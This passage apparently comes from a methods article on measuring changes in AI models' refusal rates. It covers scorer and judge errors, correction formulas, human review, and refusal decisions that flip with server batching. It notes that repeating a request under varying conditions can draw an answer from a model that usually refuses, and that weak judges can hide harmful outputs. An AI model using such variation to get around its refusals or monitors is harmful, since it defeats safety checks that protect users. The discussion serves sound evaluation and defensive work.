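Scoring errors can also make an equivalence test harder to pass, because false changes raise the discordance rate and widen the confidence interval. In a small test, this effect may be larger than the shrinkage in the measured difference.

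Scoring errors distort a relative margin more than a margin in percentage points, because the constant term added by false alarms doesn't cancel in a ratio. Suppose the share of harmful prompts that a model answers rises from 1% to 3%. With a scorer that recognises 90% of these answers but also flags 2% of refusals as harmful, the observed rate would rise from 2.9% to 4.6%. That is only a 1.6-fold increase, although the true rate has tripled. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise finds that false alarms are the main source of bias when the violating content is rare.

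A scorer that misses most failures can hide a difference between two versions of a model. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that judged automated transaction agents and recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. The paper concludes that a reported failure rate of zero from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate unless people also check some of the conversations. If a scorer like this found no harmful answers from either version of a model, the two would look identical even if one gave more of them.

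### When the scorer treats the two versions differently

The formula no longer holds if the new model's answers are easier or harder to score than the old one's. Suppose the true refusal rate falls from 95% to 92%, but the new model phrases its refusals more plainly, which raises the scorer's sensitivity from 90% to 93%. With a specificity of 80%, the observed rate would rise by 0.7 points even though the true rate fell by 3.

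An earlier version of Gringras's study identified refusals by matching keywords. Gringras later rescored the same 11,622 answers with a language-model judge, the method originally registered. The two methods agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. For DeepSeek, a measure of behaviour near the refusal boundary fell by 14.2 points under keyword scoring but rose by 3.6 points under the judge. Only the finding that map-reduce reduced needless refusals was similar under both methods, with a fall of 15.3 points by keyword and 13.7 by judge. Gringras attributes the errors to long reasoning in the scaffolded answers, which the keyword rules misclassified as partial compliance, so the scaffold changed the scoring errors as well as the answers.

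A change in scoring can make an unchanged model appear much better. Singh took a fixed set of answers to school mathematics problems and changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from the text. Measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, a larger difference than any effect of compression in that paper.

Using a language model as judge reduces these errors but doesn't remove them. Gringras's main judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 94.7% of a sample of refusal scores. In a much smaller check by GPT-5.2, the kappa (agreement corrected for chance) for the refusal benchmark was only 0.49. Agreement between judges doesn't prove that either is right, since two language models may misread the same answers in the same way.

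### Correcting for the scorer

The remedy is to have people label a sample of answers, estimate the scorer's sensitivity and specificity from those labels, and correct the result. For a single refusal rate, solving the earlier equation gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If two versions have the same scoring errors, the evaluator divides the observed change and its interval by the factor. The invented example at the start had an interval of −2.2 to +0.2 and passed at ±3. If the scorer had a factor of 0.7, the corrected interval would be about −3.1 to +0.2, and the model would fail.

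The true interval would be wider still, because the evaluator only estimates the factor. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for a single rate that includes this uncertainty, and a way to divide the human labelling between the two kinds of answer to make the interval as short as possible. The correction works badly with a poor scorer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that it becomes unstable as the factor approaches zero, when small errors in estimating the factor change the result a lot.

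That paper also points out that reusing one set of human labels for several models assumes the judge errs equally often on all of them. For a model change, the labelled sample should therefore include answers from both versions. It should also have the same mix of easy and difficult prompts as the test, since a judge that labels plain refusals accurately may mislabel evasive ones.

The easiest check is for people to read every discordant pair, which is 50 prompts in the invented example. That removes false changes, but it misses real changes where the scorer marked both answers as refusals, so the evaluator also needs to read a random sample of the pairs that appear unchanged.

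### Rare changes near the refusal boundary

Human review can greatly reduce the apparent number of changes. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) combined several experiments on whether processing requests in batches alters refusals. In the first, automated scoring of three small models found changes in 0.51% of safety results and 0.14% of capability results. One reviewer read 63 candidate changes and confirmed only 17. The other 73% were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The confirmed changes imply a rate of about 0.16% across the full set, but nobody checked the reviewer's decisions, so this figure is also uncertain.

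The direction of the changes differed from one experiment to another:

| Experiment | Changes in the unsafe direction | Changes in the safe direction |
|---|---|---|
| Three small models, different batch sizes | 26 | 18 |
| 15 models, different batch sizes | 81 | 159 |
| Different requests sharing the batch | 28 | 3 |

Across the 15 models, changes towards refusal were about twice as common as changes towards compliance, so batching does not tend to weaken refusals in every model. An automated scorer produced these counts without human review, and if it was wrong as often as in the first experiment, most of the 240 changes were scoring errors.

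The 28-to-3 split is more worrying, but it comes from about ten changes in each of three conditions. If the same prompts changed each time, the 31 changes provide much less evidence than 31 independent ones would. Kadadekar found no overall effect in that experiment, but it could reliably detect only differences of 4.7 points or more. The researchers could also confirm that requests shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases, which would make any effect harder to detect.

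Changes this rare barely affect an equivalence test. If 0.16% of decisions changed and every change were a lost refusal, the refusal rate would fall by only 0.16 points, so with enough prompts the model would pass at ±1. For most users this is a sensible verdict. Among a million harmful requests, about 1,600 decisions would change, and if they split evenly between lost and new refusals, the number of harmful answers would stay the same.

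A passed equivalence test is less reassuring when someone can repeat a request. Suppose a model refuses a particular request 90% of the time, depending on what else the server is processing. A test that sends the request once will probably record a refusal, but a person who sends it ten times under varying conditions has about a 65% chance of getting an answer. For the most severe harms, a developer should run each prompt at several batch sizes and count the prompt as a failure if the model answers even once.

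This check matters more for some models than for others. Across the 15 models, between zero and 2.39% of safety results changed. This share had no detectable link with the type of safety training, but it correlated strongly (0.91) with how often the wording of the output changed. Kadadekar suggests using changes in wording as an early warning, since a program can easily compare two texts without judging them. Part of the correlation may come from scoring errors, because every reworded answer gives the scorer another chance to make a mistake.

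Developers can also remove the variation by using batch-invariant kernels, which are low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Kadadekar reran 55 of the candidate prompts on a single type of server, 22 results changed with the ordinary routines. None changed with the batch-invariant ones, and the text stayed identical. This makes a test result easier to reproduce in service, provided that the developer uses the same routines in testing and in service. It doesn't make a borderline prompt safe, because the model may now answer it every time.
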